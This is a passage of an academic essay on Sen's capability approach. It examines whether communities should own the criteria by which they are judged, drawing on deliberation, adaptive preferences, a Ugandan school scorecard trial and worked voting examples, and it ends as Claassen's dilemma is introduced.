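Baujard and Gilardone (2015) argue in *Sen is not a capability theorist* that most readers have misunderstood Sen's refusal. Economists usually build a theory of justice by deciding what makes each person's life go well, then choosing a rule for combining the results into a ranking of social arrangements. Utilitarians, for example, measure utility and add it up. Many commentators think Sen replaced utility with capability but left the theory unfinished, since he provides neither a list of capabilities nor a rule for combining them.

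Baujard and Gilardone think Sen rejects the whole scheme. When they interviewed him with Maurice Salles in 2010, he thumped the table and said, "I'm not a capability theorist!" He compared the demand to "operationalize" capability with asking John Stuart Mill how to operationalize liberty. He added that public reasoning might favour state education in France but not in the United States, and that one could respect both conclusions.

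Baujard and Gilardone read capability as a step in Sen's argument against utility and Rawls's primary goods. Sen could show that capability is a better measure than either without showing that it is the best one. They add that an expert who decides in advance to assess people by their capabilities has already chosen for everyone what counts as doing well, even if she lets them write the list. They think that if people deliberated properly and chose to value happiness alongside freedom, the result would be consistent with Sen's idea of justice.

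They are right that Sen never meant capability to cover the whole of justice. In his 2005 article, he said that calling his view a capability-based theory of justice was like using "England" to mean Britain. But England is a large part of Britain, and in the same note he called capability a principal part of his theory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was only a step in an argument.

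Sen also gives reasons for thinking that income is a poor measure of advantage, and those reasons would still hold if a community deliberated and chose income. He could respect the community's right to decide and still tell its members that they had made a mistake. He would be defending capability as one participant in the discussion, leaving the decision to everyone. Baujard and Gilardone come close to this view when they describe his defence of capability as a proposal for public discussion. In later work (2016), they look for his constructive contribution in positional objectivity instead.

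### Who takes part, and on what terms?

Sen gives public reasoning much weight but offers few details about how it should work. In the 2005 article, he quotes Nelson Mandela recalling local meetings in Mqhekezweni, where chiefs, shopkeepers and labourers could all speak, although some speakers may have counted for more than others. Sen does not say who set the agenda, how the meetings reached decisions, or what people could do if they disagreed with the outcome.

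Wells describes two opposite complaints about this gap. Some critics want Sen to state the conditions that would make democratic discussion fair. Others, including Stewart and Deneulin, think he is naive about real politics, in which people struggle for power and the poorest usually have the least.

Wells replies on Sen's behalf that Sen is trying to move an existing public to act against gross injustices. People can see that child malnutrition is wrong without a theory of ideal democracy. Sen expects them to press their demands through the political system they have and to improve it as they go, for instance by extending the vote to those who lack it.

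This is convincing about malnutrition, but it helps the residents of districts A and B less. If they weight the capabilities differently, they may not agree on which district ranks first. The result would then depend on who takes part and how they settle disagreements. Sen admitted in *Development as Freedom* that the democratic search for agreement can be "extremely messy". The residents would still need to know whether to take a vote, and whether people from both districts should be able to vote.

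Argenton and Rossi's *A Pluralist Critique of Sen's Constructive Argument for Democracy* challenges Sen's argument that democracy is valuable because it helps to form values. They accuse him of a moralistic bias in favour of liberalism. They think his account of which preferences should enter the deliberation does not match his professed respect for the diversity of people's values.

A man in district A might believe that scripture settles the place of women and that nobody should debate it. Sen would let him speak but expect him to give reasons that others can examine. The man would give up part of what he believes by accepting those terms. If he refused and stayed away, the other residents would form the district's values through discussion without him.

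Examples like this cast doubt on the idea that the values formed through discussion belong equally to everyone. They do not refute Sen's claim that discussion changes what people value, which the case of family size supports. Sen could answer that letting the man close the subject would be no more neutral, because it would silence the women who want to discuss it. This is a good reason to keep the discussion open, but it is a moral reason that Sen needs before any discussion begins. Jansson (2015) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that relying on such a prior value makes Sen's procedure perfectionist.

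## Why should a community own the criteria by which it is judged?

Sen's claim that discussion changes what people value is a reason to hold discussions, but it does not show that the participants should have the last word. A ministry could hold excellent public meetings in districts A and B, learn a good deal from them, and then choose the evaluation criteria itself. Defenders of community ownership think the people being assessed should have the authority to propose, decide and revise the criteria. They can appeal to agency, knowledge, legitimacy and practical use, but these considerations do not all support the same amount of authority.

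### Agency

In Sen's work, an agent is someone who decides for herself and acts on her own aims, instead of just living with what others decide. Sen holds that exclusion from political life is a serious loss, even for people who would not have taken part. Crocker (2008), in *The Capability Approach and Deliberative Democracy*, is surprised that Sen does not also give the reason that when people have no part in politics, somebody else runs their lives. Crocker thinks Sen should say that democracy is good in itself because it lets people exercise agency together.

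Crocker's example is the Huaorani, a small people in the Ecuadorian Amazon whose region is changing quickly as oil companies and settlers move in. In the village of Quehueire Ono, they kept much of their traditional life but adopted some modern tools, including literacy, which they came to prize. An outside planner might also have recommended literacy, but he values that the Huaorani themselves decided what to keep and what to adopt.

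The argument's premise is that people should run their own lives and should have a part in running their community's shared life. Evaluation criteria influence what officials notice and pay for, so choosing them is part of running that shared life. The argument is weakest where it moves from a person to a community. In a district of 10,000 adults, hardly anyone's vote changes the result, and a resident on the losing side lives under criteria that other people chose.

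Crocker also appeals to equality, since a democratic decision treats every adult member as having the same worth. Even the resident who lost the vote, who may have had no effect on the result, counted for as much as anyone else. That would not have been true if the ministry had decided.

Agency does not always require taking part. In *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, Crocker (2006) argues that if someone else ends a famine that threatens me, both my agency and my well-being increase, because I would have ended it if I could. Sen similarly describes a diner who asks a friend to order for her because the friend knows the restaurant and the diner's tastes. An expert who chose exactly the criteria residents would have chosen might seem to serve them in the same way.

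### Would imposing the right list wrong anyone?

Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect, which capabilities describe, concerns what a person can achieve. The process aspect concerns how things come about, including whether she makes her own choices and whether the procedures are fair.

Sen illustrates the difference between the opportunity and process aspects of freedom with a woman called Natasha, who has thought it over and decided to go out for the evening. If the self-appointed guardians of her society make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, they violate both aspects. If they instead order her to go out, she does what she had planned, but they still violate the process aspect by forcing her. Sen adds that the order may also reduce her opportunities, since having alternatives can be part of an opportunity, but it mainly violates the process aspect.

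Suppose a ministry imposes on district A the same criteria its residents would have chosen. By analogy with Natasha's case, the ministry has wronged the residents even though the criteria are right. The analogy extends Sen's point about personal freedom to a public decision, and the two cases differ in several ways.

The guardians force Natasha to act, whereas a capability list mainly specifies what officials should provide, and residents are free to ignore the opportunities it gives them. Natasha's evening is also her own business, while the criteria for a district affect everyone who lives there. A resident can therefore claim at most an equal share in the decision about those criteria, not the authority that Natasha has over her evening.

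Natasha had also made up her mind before the guardians intervened, whereas the residents of A may have no settled view until they have talked. If Sen is right that discussion forms values, there may be no fact about what they "would have chosen anyway", and the ministry cannot defend itself by saying that it guessed correctly.

Another of Sen's examples, the criminal trial, fits better because a trial, like the choice of criteria, is a public procedure that affects other people. He says that sentencing someone without a proper trial can violate her rights whatever the outcome of a fair trial would have been. But a defendant has a right to be heard, not to decide the verdict or write the law. The comparison suggests that the ministry wrongs residents if it imposes even the right list without hearing them. To show that residents should make the decision, we also need the premise of equality.

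The seriousness of the wrong depends on how the criteria are used. A scholar who ranks A and B by her own criteria in a journal article forces nothing on anyone, but a ministry that closes clinics because of its ranking imposes its criteria on the community. Even then, the wrong may sometimes be worth committing, for instance if consulting everybody would delay clean water during a cholera outbreak.

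### Knowledge

The American philosopher John Dewey, whom Crocker quotes, wrote that "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Similarly, people who live a certain life know things about its demands that an assessor may miss.

In a Ugandan trial, for example, Zeitlin, Bategeka and colleagues (2011), in *Management and motivation in Ugandan primary schools*, had school committees draw up scorecards for monitoring their own schools. Economists who study such schools often concentrate on teachers' absences, but only 17 per cent of the committees chose to monitor absence or lateness. They included staff housing most often. People in remote schools usually gave the lack of housing as the main cause of absence.

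The choice may also reflect who sat on the committees. Besides the head teacher, three of the eleven members were teachers, who stood to gain from better housing. Pupils had one representative, typically the school's guidance counsellor. The project's leaders had also encouraged committees to be constructive and avoid blaming people, which may have discouraged them from listing absence. The scorecards therefore reflected local interests and outside advice as well as local knowledge.

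People can also lack knowledge about their own lives. Sen gives the example of rural Indian women who underestimated their ill health. But the more basic weakness is that a careful expert could ask residents what they know and still make the decision herself. Dewey's answer was that experts as a class drift away from common interests and acquire private ones. If he is right, an expert who learns of a problem from residents may not care enough to fix it. That is a reason for residents to have some power over her, though the power to dismiss her might be enough, without owning the criteria.

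### Legitimacy

Criteria that guide the use of public money and power need more justification than criteria in a scholarly article. A district that scores badly may lose funds or be supervised more closely. If officials may use such power only with the consent of the people subject to it, they also need those people's consent to the criteria that guide its use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sen the similar view that philosophers and social scientists may offer ideas, but the people concerned are the legitimate source of decisions.

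A community can, however, consent to criteria it did not write. Wells describes Gram Vikas, an Indian organisation that brings sanitation and running water to villages and also wants to change traditional social roles there. It states its values openly and will not negotiate over them. But it includes every head of household in the decision, arranges visits to villages that have finished the work, and leaves people free to refuse and pursue a government scheme instead. Wells thinks this meets the standard of free, prior and informed consent. If so, the villagers' acceptance of the organisation's criteria is legitimate.

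It is also unclear whose consent counts. Heads of household may not speak for everyone at home, and taxpayers elsewhere may also be entitled to a say because they provide some of the money. The argument from legitimacy therefore gives residents a strong claim to refuse criteria, but a weaker claim to be the only people who write them.

### Use

People may also be more willing to act on criteria they helped to set. Wells argues that if a society already agrees that everyone should be able to appear in public without shame, it can ask why some people cannot. He suggests that for women in Saudi Arabia, the reason would be social norms, not the price of clothes or transport. Because people had already accepted the criterion, they would find it easier to see those norms as unjust.

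The Ugandan trial tested something close to this. Zeitlin and colleagues randomly divided 100 rural primary schools into three groups. Thirty received a standard scorecard, which the researchers had designed with officials and aid organisations. In another 30, the school committee received the same training but designed its own scorecard. The remaining 40 were the control group. In both scorecard groups, committee members assessed the school each term, met to agree on the results, set targets and reported to parents. The scorecards ran from late 2009 to November 2010.

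Test scores rose by about 0.19 standard deviations in the schools that designed their own scorecards, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. In schools that used the standard scorecard, the estimated rise was about 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Zeitlin and colleagues conclude that designing the scorecard seems to have given people a stronger sense of ownership.

The evidence from test scores is weaker than this suggests. The larger effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference between the two scorecards was not significant. If both worked equally well, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. The evidence on pupils' attendance is stronger. The self-designed scorecard raised attendance by 8 to 10 per cent, significantly more than the standard one in all but one of the researchers' analyses. Neither scorecard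 reduced the number of dropouts.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of owning the scorecard from the effect of having suitable targets. A committee that writes its own scorecard may work harder because the scorecard is its own, or it may have chosen targets that suit the school better. If the better targets explain the result, an expert who knew the school well could have done as much good.

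Research on local control over schools gives mixed results. Kabay (2020) cites a review of studies from low- and middle-income countries with 19 estimates of the effect on learning. Five were positive, one was negative, and 13 were neutral or insignificant. Those studies concern school management in general, so they provide little direct evidence about who should write the criteria, but they make it unsafe to assume that local control improves results.

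The argument from use is also conditional, because it would favour the experts if their criteria produced better schools. And people can act energetically on badly chosen criteria.

### Why Crocker thinks deliberation is required

Crocker argues that Sen's approach requires both elections and deliberative democracy, in which people exchange reasons before they decide. He finds ten kinds of choice that Sen leaves to communities, including who takes part, how the group decides, which capabilities count, how much weight each gets, and where to set thresholds. A community may also have to choose between curing people who are ill now and preventing later illness, or between a fairer distribution and a larger total. It has to interpret general capabilities too, since appearing in public without shame requires different things in a Costa Rican rainforest and on the Norwegian tundra.

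Counting preferences may not settle such choices. Suppose district A can afford to improve only one thing, and its residents form three equal groups. The first group ranks schooling first, safe movement second and a say in the council third. The second ranks safe movement first, then the council, then schooling. The third ranks the council first, then schooling, then safe movement. Two thirds of residents prefer schooling to safe movement, two thirds prefer safe movement to the council, and two thirds prefer the council to schooling. Whichever option the district chooses, there is another that a majority prefers.

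Crocker turns to other theorists of democracy for details that Sen leaves out about how discussion should work. He takes three ideals from Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. People should offer reasons that others could accept (reciprocity), conduct the process in the open (publicity), and answer to the people they represent and the people their decisions bind (accountability).

Crocker takes a four-stage process from the philosopher Henry Richardson: people make proposals, argue about them, reach an informal agreement, and turn it into an official decision, often by a vote. They need not agree on their reasons. One resident of A might want street lights so that girls can get home from school, and another so that shops can open in the evening, and both could vote to put safe movement first. Sometimes people revise their aims as well as their plans, which Richardson calls deep compromise. Crocker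 does not require unanimity, because that would let a single dissenter preserve an unjust status quo.

This adds to Sen's approach, but deliberation breaks the cycle only if some residents change their rankings or find a proposal that several groups can support. If neither happens, the district still needs a rule for deciding.

Crocker's word "requires" is also too strong for the capability approach as a whole. The ten choices show that somebody has to exercise judgment, but not that it must be the community. Someone who accepts capability as a measure of advantage could leave the judgment to experts. Crocker's conclusion depends on his premises about agency and equality, which Sen largely shares. Crocker therefore makes a good case that Sen's version of the approach requires democratic deliberation, but a much weaker case that the general framework does.

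A community might prefer to obey its traditional leaders rather than deliberate. Crocker (2007), in *Deliberative Participation in Local Development*, would accept this if the members knew the alternatives, chose freely and could leave. A group may also decide to defer to one of its members on a particular project. On this view, ownership includes the power to delegate. But if a community can never take that power back, it no longer seems to own its criteria.

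### Degrees of ownership

Officials who say that a community "took part" in choosing criteria may mean very different things.

| What residents can do | What others may still decide |
|---|---|
| Give opinions when consulted | Whether to act on those opinions |
| Ratify or reject a draft | What the draft contains |
| Propose items | Which proposals to adopt and how much they count |
| Set weights | Which capabilities are on the list |
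| Revise the criteria later | What the criteria are until then |

Residents may have some of these powers without the others, and one power can achieve little alone. Suppose the residents of A and B persuade the ministry to add safe movement and a say in the council to schooling and health, but the ministry gives each new item only 5 per cent of the weight. If schooling and health share the rest equally, A still leads, by 80 to 69.5. If residents instead control the weights but the ministry limits the list to schooling and health, no weights can put B first, because A is ahead on both.

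How much a community's ratification means depends on what happens if it refuses. The villagers who dealt with Gram Vikas could turn to the government instead, but a poor district that will lose all its funding unless it accepts the ministry's draft has no such freedom.

Crocker's scale of participation runs from belonging to a group without attending its meetings to deliberating about the decision. He distinguishes consultation, in which officials may ignore what they hear, from petitioning, in which they have a duty to consider it. In three development projects in Pakistan, local groups discussed and ranked the projects' effects on their lives, but Oxfam alone decided whether to continue the funding. Crocker thinks the groups and Oxfam should arguably have deliberated together.

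*Deliberative Participation in Local Development* (Crocker, 2008), a longer version of the article, describes how the development ethicist Denis Goulet classified participation by when people enter a decision. They may join when someone first diagnoses the problem, or only once a plan is under way. Goulet thought earlier entry made for better participation. Crocker agrees that it expresses more agency, but adds that people can enter early and still only listen.

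In 1969, Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation on a ladder on which higher is always better. She put "citizen control" on the top rung and classed the lowest five of the eight rungs as non-participation or tokenism. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, objects to building such a strong judgment into a classification when people disagree about what participation is.

The arguments for ownership support different powers. Local knowledge is a reason to consult residents and let them propose criteria. Legitimacy requires at least that residents can reject a draft. Agency and equality support a stronger power, control over how the criteria are weighted and revised. The power to revise is especially valuable because it lets people correct a bad decision about any of the other powers, including a decision to delegate them.

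### Who is the community?

Somebody has to decide who may use these powers, and Crocker describes the difficulty without claiming to solve it. If the group decides who belongs, it has already left some people out of that decision. If everyone affected belongs, a person on the other side of the world may get the same vote as a resident. One of the projects in Pakistan grew roses, and some neighbours envied the growers' success. The project affected these neighbours, but Crocker doubts that this entitled them to take part in the group's decisions.

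Residence is a simpler test, but it produces odd results too. A teacher who commutes to district A may know its schools better than most residents and will have to act on the criteria. A migrant who lives there without citizenship is subject to its officials but may have no vote. Villagers downstream may drink water that A pollutes.

Giving different people different powers helps. Crocker suggests that outsiders might have a voice without an equal vote, and mentions Gutmann and Thompson's proposal for forums where foreigners could put their claims to a country's legislators. Sen also gives distant people a hearing but no vote, since he wants their arguments to expose local prejudice. The teacher could propose items, and the villagers downstream might need a veto over criteria that left out the river. The migrant has the strongest claim to full membership, because the criteria govern her daily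 life as much as anyone's.

Future people are harder to include. They cannot ratify a draft or vote, and the power to revise the criteria will be of little use to them if earlier residents have emptied the aquifer. Crocker writes that choosing between capabilities now and capabilities later is one of the choices a community must make, and notes that Sen generally criticises development strategies that sacrifice living people to future generations. But someone has to speak for future people, who cannot choose or dismiss their representative. Her authority must rest on an argument about what the living owe them, and a proceduralist has to make that argument much as a philosopher who proposes a list of capabilities would.

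### When communities choose different criteria

Suppose the residents of A decide to count only schooling and health, while those of B count all four capabilities, and each district weights its items equally. Each district then ranks first by its own criteria. Residents can still tell whether their own district is improving, but the two districts no longer share a ranking.

Different criteria do not always produce conflicting rankings. If A's residents had chosen health and safe movement with equal weights, B would have led by 70 to 60 on A's criteria as well as on its own. When the rankings do conflict, a ministry that has to divide money between the districts needs a common standard.

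The districts could send representatives to a joint body to agree on a shared standard, much as Crocker suggests that neighbouring counties might form a committee to handle shared problems. Each could keep additional criteria for local use. Both would give up some control, but neither would have to accept a standard the other had written. A joint body would also make it harder for a district to choose criteria just to win funding. If funds went to the worst-off district, for example, A would have a reason to emphasise safe movement and B a reason to leave it out.

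The researchers in Uganda faced the same difficulty. The schools that designed their own scorecards all designed different ones, so the researchers could not use them to compare schools and used national tests and unannounced visits instead. The committees chose what to monitor in their own schools, but other people chose how to measure whether this worked.

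## Can a community's own deliberation be trusted?

Residents who choose their own evaluation criteria can still choose badly. Some may not ask for what they lack because they have stopped expecting it. Others may ask and be outvoted, or keep quiet because a landlord or a husband is listening. Sen used adaptive preferences as an objection to measuring welfare by happiness or desire, but Robeyns notes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that the capability approach can have the same problem. If people's wishes decide which capabilities count, the list may omit those they have become used to lacking.

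### Wants that deprivation has shaped

*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) discusses the common observation that a rural Indian woman asked about her personal welfare may find the question unintelligible, or answer by describing how her family is doing. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare has no use in such societies. Sen disagrees, because illness and hunger harm a woman whether or not she thinks in terms of her own welfare. Her outlook also helps preserve inequality within the family, because a woman who thinks only of the family is unlikely to protest when its men and boys get more food and medical care. An assessor who hears no protest may then wrongly conclude that the family shares things equally.

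Nussbaum gives a similar example in a book from 2000. Women in a dry part of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not regard their conditions as unhealthy, since they had known no others.

Adaptation can also harm people who have no part in the discussion. Wells cites Sen's research on children's health in India, which found that girls had to be much sicker than boys before their parents took them to hospital. The parents thought girls needed less care and did not see this as discrimination. If these parents met to choose criteria for their district, they might all sincerely leave out equal care for girls.

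*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier people report more illness than poorer people in Indian surveys, although mortality and life expectancy figures usually show that the poor are worse off. A district that placed its clinics by asking people how ill they felt could put them in the wrong neighbourhoods. Adaptation may be only part of the explanation, since people who can afford a doctor also learn about more of their illnesses.

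Theorists disagree about what makes a preference adaptive. The philosopher Jon Elster, who introduced the term, had in mind the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. An applicant rejected by a prestigious university may, without noticing, come to prefer not to go there. If the university later accepts her, she wants to go again.

Nussbaum also looks at what the person wants. For her, a preference is adaptive if it goes against an item on her list and grew out of ignorance, injustice or blind habit. She would disregard a habitual preference for having no political rights but count an equally habitual preference for having them. Sen has no list of correct wants. As Wells reads him, he worries that deprived people give up hoping for a better life in order to survive, and so lose some of their ability to examine their own values.

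A community can use Nussbaum's account to check its own deliberation only if it already accepts her list. Sen's account fits community ownership better, but it gives participants less help deciding which of their wishes to doubt.

The economist David Clark thinks theorists have made too much of adaptation. In one survey he reports, 90 per cent of respondents without access to medical facilities said that people need such facilities to get by. But two thirds of those living in shacks thought a shack was enough to get by, compared with a quarter of those in houses or flats. People may therefore adapt to bad housing but not to a lack of medical facilities, so it is unsafe to dismiss everything a poor community says just because some of its wants are adaptive. Clark also suspects that some theorists like the idea of adaptation because it lets them put their own views ahead of poor people's. Sen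 has replied that adaptation is a special problem and gives theorists no general licence to claim they know better.

### Khader's account

The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences without treating the people who have them as unable to judge. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for their flourishing, and that they might change if they examined it and had better conditions.

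Someone can meet all three conditions and still reason well. Khader thinks deprived people usually want what is good for them in some parts of life even if they have given it up in others. A woman who eats last at every meal may fight hard to keep her own savings.

Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make about such people:

- They take a choice among bad options for a real preference.
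- They overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. A woman may risk HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her his income and her physical safety.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

All three mistakes are possible in district A, where few women ask for a say in the council. Some may fear what their husbands would do, and some may have no time. Others may get what they want from the council through a women's association that the assessor has never heard of. Only a woman who thinks she has no business in politics is likely to have an adaptive preference. Discussion might change her mind, but it wouldn't help a woman who has to cook while the council meets.

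Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because an outsider starts with a view of what is good for people, though a vague and minimal one. The outsider and the people concerned then work out together what flourishing requires in their circumstances and how to change those circumstances.

In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader explains why she will not call oppressed people non-autonomous. We usually defer to people's judgments about their own lives because we regard them as autonomous. Some feminist philosophers have redefined autonomy to require acceptable options or freedom from sexist norms. Under these definitions, women with the fewest options have the weakest claim to make their own decisions.

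Khader gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry the man her parents have chosen. She may dream of a career, but there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. An official who thinks she cannot judge for herself has little reason to ask why she is leaving. He may try to raise her aspirations when she needs a job, or make her stay in a school where she faces violence.

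The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader infers what autonomy is from a view about what is right to say to people. It may be disrespectful to tell women to abandon parts of their culture, but it doesn't follow that they formed their preferences autonomously. The reviewer also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive if it is a sensible choice in bad conditions.

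The first objection is fair as philosophy, but it matters less when a community is choosing criteria. Even if a woman formed some of her preferences without autonomy, she may know more about her life than anyone else at the meeting, and that is reason enough to give her a say. The second objection supports Khader's warning, since it implies that outsiders mistake a lack of good options for adaptive preferences. Khader admits that her method has difficulty with people who, after discussion, still do not prefer to flourish. The outsider then has to give way or overrule them.

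### A vote among 100 adults

People who know what they lack can still fail to get it onto a list. In a hypothetical village of 60 men and 40 women, each adult names three capabilities. Every man names a decent income, usable roads and a voice in the council. Every woman names a decent income, clean water and safety at home.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Roads | 60 | 0 | 60 |
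| Council voice | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Water | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Safety at home | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the three most popular items form the list, the village will assess itself by income, roads and a say in the council. Every woman named safety at home, but it would be left off the list, so violence at home could double without changing the village's score. This would happen even though nobody cheated and each adult had the same number of choices.

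The result depends partly on what the ballot records. Suppose people rank their choices, giving three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third. The men rank income first, then roads, then council voice, while the women rank safety first, then water, then income. Income now gets 220 points, roads and safety 120 each, water 80 and council voice 60. Safety makes the list although nobody has changed their mind, because the ballot now records that the women rank it first.

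The original count also assumed the women would vote for what they wanted. If people vote by raising their hands, 30 of the women might vote for roads instead of safety because their husbands are watching. Roads would then get 90 votes and safety 10, and anyone who read the minutes would think few women cared about safety.

Separate meetings would let the women speak more freely and bring the figure for safety back to 40. Safety would still not make the list, so the village would need a rule for combining the two results. It could give the meetings equal weight by averaging the percentage of men and the percentage of women who named each item. Income would then score 100 per cent and the other four items 50 per cent each, so the men and women would have to negotiate over the two remaining places. But each woman's choice would count one and a half times as much as each man's, which is hard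 to reconcile with Crocker's argument that a democratic decision treats all adults as equals.

The village could also reserve one of the three places on the list for an item the women choose. The list would then contain income, either water or safety, and either roads or council voice. This guarantees the women one item, but if they choose water, safety is still missing. The village would also have to decide which groups deserve a reserved place. A landless woman may have more in common with a landless man than with the landowner's wife, who may do most of the talking at the women's meeting.

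Requiring people to exchange reasons before they vote, by contrast, gives them a chance to change their minds. The women could explain that injuries keep them from earning and frighten their children. If 11 of the 60 men were persuaded to name safety instead of roads, safety would have 51 votes and roads 49, and the list would be income, council voice and safety. But a man could answer that what happens in his house is private, and a woman who described the violence in public might suffer more of it that evening. The women would be safer if they met first and chose someone to present their reasons without naming anyone.

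### Elites, information and silence

A small group can dominate a discussion as easily as a majority can. Suppose a scheme would bring five landowners in the village 1,000 rupees each and cost the other 95 adults 60 rupees each. The village as a whole would lose 700 rupees. The landowners have good reason to attend every meeting about it, while few labourers would give up a day's wages to save 60 rupees.

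Something similar happens in national politics. Gasper (2020), in *Amartya Sen, social theorizing and contemporary India*, notes Sen's own view that rich Indian farmers have used their political influence to keep food prices high in a country with large food surpluses and widespread malnutrition. Sen and Drèze have found that affluent groups dominate public discussion in India and that the media largely ignore the lives of half the population. Voters who rarely hear about hunger in other districts are unlikely to include adequate nourishment in a list of capabilities that count.

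Gasper accuses Sen of idealising public reasoning and neglecting power. In Gasper's view, Sen uses the word "democracy" both for elections as they exist and for an ideal of calm, open discussion, and so credits real elections with the merits of ideal discussion. Politicians often persuade people with myths, heroes and enemies rather than reasons. When democracy disappoints, Sen tends to recommend practising it more vigorously and improving education. But India's democracy has provided far too little education for the poor, so Sen's remedy depends on the institution that has failed to educate them.

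Gasper also agrees with Nussbaum that discussing justice case by case, without priorities fixed in a constitution, leaves too much power with those who already have it. He adds that B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader known as the father of India's constitution, knew the constitution would achieve little without a battle against caste. This weakens the case for a fixed list too, because powerful people can obstruct constitutional guarantees just as they can dominate a meeting.

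In a later article, *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023), Gasper quotes the social policy scholar Hartley Dean, who warns that agreement reached in public deliberation may conceal conflict and oppression. Gasper also suggests reading Sen more generously, as drawing attention to a desirable possibility rather than describing how most democracies work.

Sen knows about these inequalities, since much of the evidence comes from his own books. The more serious charge is that he does not explain how an unequal society could come to hold a fair discussion. He and Drèze propose that the poor organise politically and that privileged people support them. Deneulin (2005), in *Promoting Human Freedoms under Conditions of Inequalities*, asks how either could happen where the elite is indifferent to the poor and stops them from organising.

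Jean-Michel Bonvin and Francesco Laruffa, whom Gasper also discusses, reply that the capability approach can be used to study this problem. They ask how far each person has a "capability for voice", meaning a real opportunity to speak and be heard, and look for improvements whatever a society's starting point. In the village, a researcher could record who spoke, whose proposals reached the ballot and whose were adopted. Women are 40 per cent of the adults, but the list includes nothing that only women named. Such records would show the men the effects of their procedure but would not force them to change it.

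### Minimum conditions for taking part

Deneulin argues that Sen needs standards for the process of deciding as well as for its results. People can use their political freedom in ways that reduce other freedoms, for example by demanding more money for the army than for primary health care.

She begins with the philosopher James Bohman, who thinks fair deliberation needs a floor and a ceiling. Below the floor, people lack the skills or information to take part effectively, and more powerful speakers can treat their silence as consent. Above the ceiling, a person has too much influence for others to really contest what he wants. Good schools and accessible information would bring more people up to the floor. The ceiling is harder to enforce, because nobody can take away a landowner's education. But a village could stop him from chairing the meeting or paying for the meal afterwards.

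Deneulin thinks that even equal and well-informed citizens can decide unjustly. They might agree, after a fair discussion, that immigrants who have lived in the country for less than five years should have no basic health care or primary schooling. She therefore adds requirements that direct the process towards what is good for people, drawing on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom and Nussbaum's list. She calls the result a "thick vague theory of political freedom". The phrase adapts Nussbaum's earlier description of her own theory as thick, because it covered every area of human life, and vague, because it left the details to each society.

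| Deneulin's requirement | What it asks of a community | What it could mean in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Help those below a threshold first | Ask who is unsafe at home before counting votes |
| Non-arbitrariness | Give reasons for favouring an aim or a group | The men explain why roads should come before safety |
| Ethical efficiency | Revise aims and methods in the light of results | If women cannot reach a refuge, build the road to it first |
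| Non-compensation | Do not pursue one part of well-being by damaging another | Do not build a road that cuts off the water supply |

Deneulin illustrates ethical efficiency with a community that spends heavily on girls' education but sees little improvement because girls face violence and humiliation at school. The community may have to make the girls' physical safety its first aim. Non-compensation is harder to satisfy. A dam can bring a region electricity and better clinics while destroying the villages in its way. Following Nussbaum, Deneulin suggests looking for other energy sources or using less energy. This is sensible, but where no alternative exists, people cannot use the requirement to decide which loss to accept.

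She also considers the objection that people are not free if they must use their political freedom in an approved way. She replies first that political freedom is only one part of well-being, so a community may have to limit it when some people use it to deny others health care or schooling. She adds that the requirements do not produce a single correct answer, so the community still makes the final judgment, and that each community can work out the details for itself.

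These replies are in tension. If the requirements are only a guide, they respect the villagers' freedom, but the men can ignore the requirements and leave safety off the list. Letting someone enforce them gives the women more protection but takes the final say away from the village. The first reply is the strongest, because the men's political freedom does not include a right to keep the women unsafe. But applying it requires knowing which deprivations matter and where the threshold lies, so Deneulin may have brought back a list in the form of a procedure.

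### Would outsiders do better?

The faults of community deliberation are a reason to let an expert choose only if the expert would judge better. Privileged people adapt to their circumstances too, and Gasper notes that they can become blind to their privileges or regard them as normal. An official who has always had running water may not think to ask who fetches water in a village. He works in the same unequal society as the villagers and probably hears more from landowners than from labourers. How he sees things, like how they do, depends on what Sen calls his position. A researcher's choice of questions can introduce further biases.

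Khader adds that outsiders often cannot see what people would lose from a change. A girl whose wedding is stopped by an official may lose her one chance of escaping severe poverty, and the official loses nothing if he is wrong. But outsiders and residents do not always make the same mistakes. The parents who delayed taking their daughters to hospital might have learned from a doctor who compared girls' and boys' records. This is a good reason to let outsiders question a community's criteria, but a much weaker reason to let them choose those criteria.

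Discussion can also reveal adaptation. Sen holds that women's sense of their own interests can change sharply when gender becomes a political issue or when they start earning money outside the home. The women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh, for example, began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker after a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation.

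The programme came from outside, so the case does not show that a community will discover its adaptive preferences on its own. Discussion does not always reveal these preferences either. If the women had talked only in front of people who benefited from their silence, they might have gone on saying that nothing was wrong. Their acceptance would have been better evidence of what they valued if they had known how women lived elsewhere, had a real alternative, and been able to complain without punishment. If women in those conditions still decline something on a philosopher's list, their choice is much harder to dismiss as an adaptive preference.

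## Does a fair procedure already presuppose a list?

Deneulin wanted to improve how communities make decisions, and in doing so she may have brought back a list of capabilities. Claassen thinks every proceduralist will end up with one too. In *Making Capability Lists*, he argues that anyone who leaves the selection of capabilities to democracy needs a theory of democracy, and that such a theory already selects some capabilities. He also denies that a philosopher who writes a list has to bypass the public.

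### Claassen's dilemma

Proceduralists say that only the people concerned can legitimately decide which capabilities count. Claassen's objection, which Wells quotes at length, has six steps:

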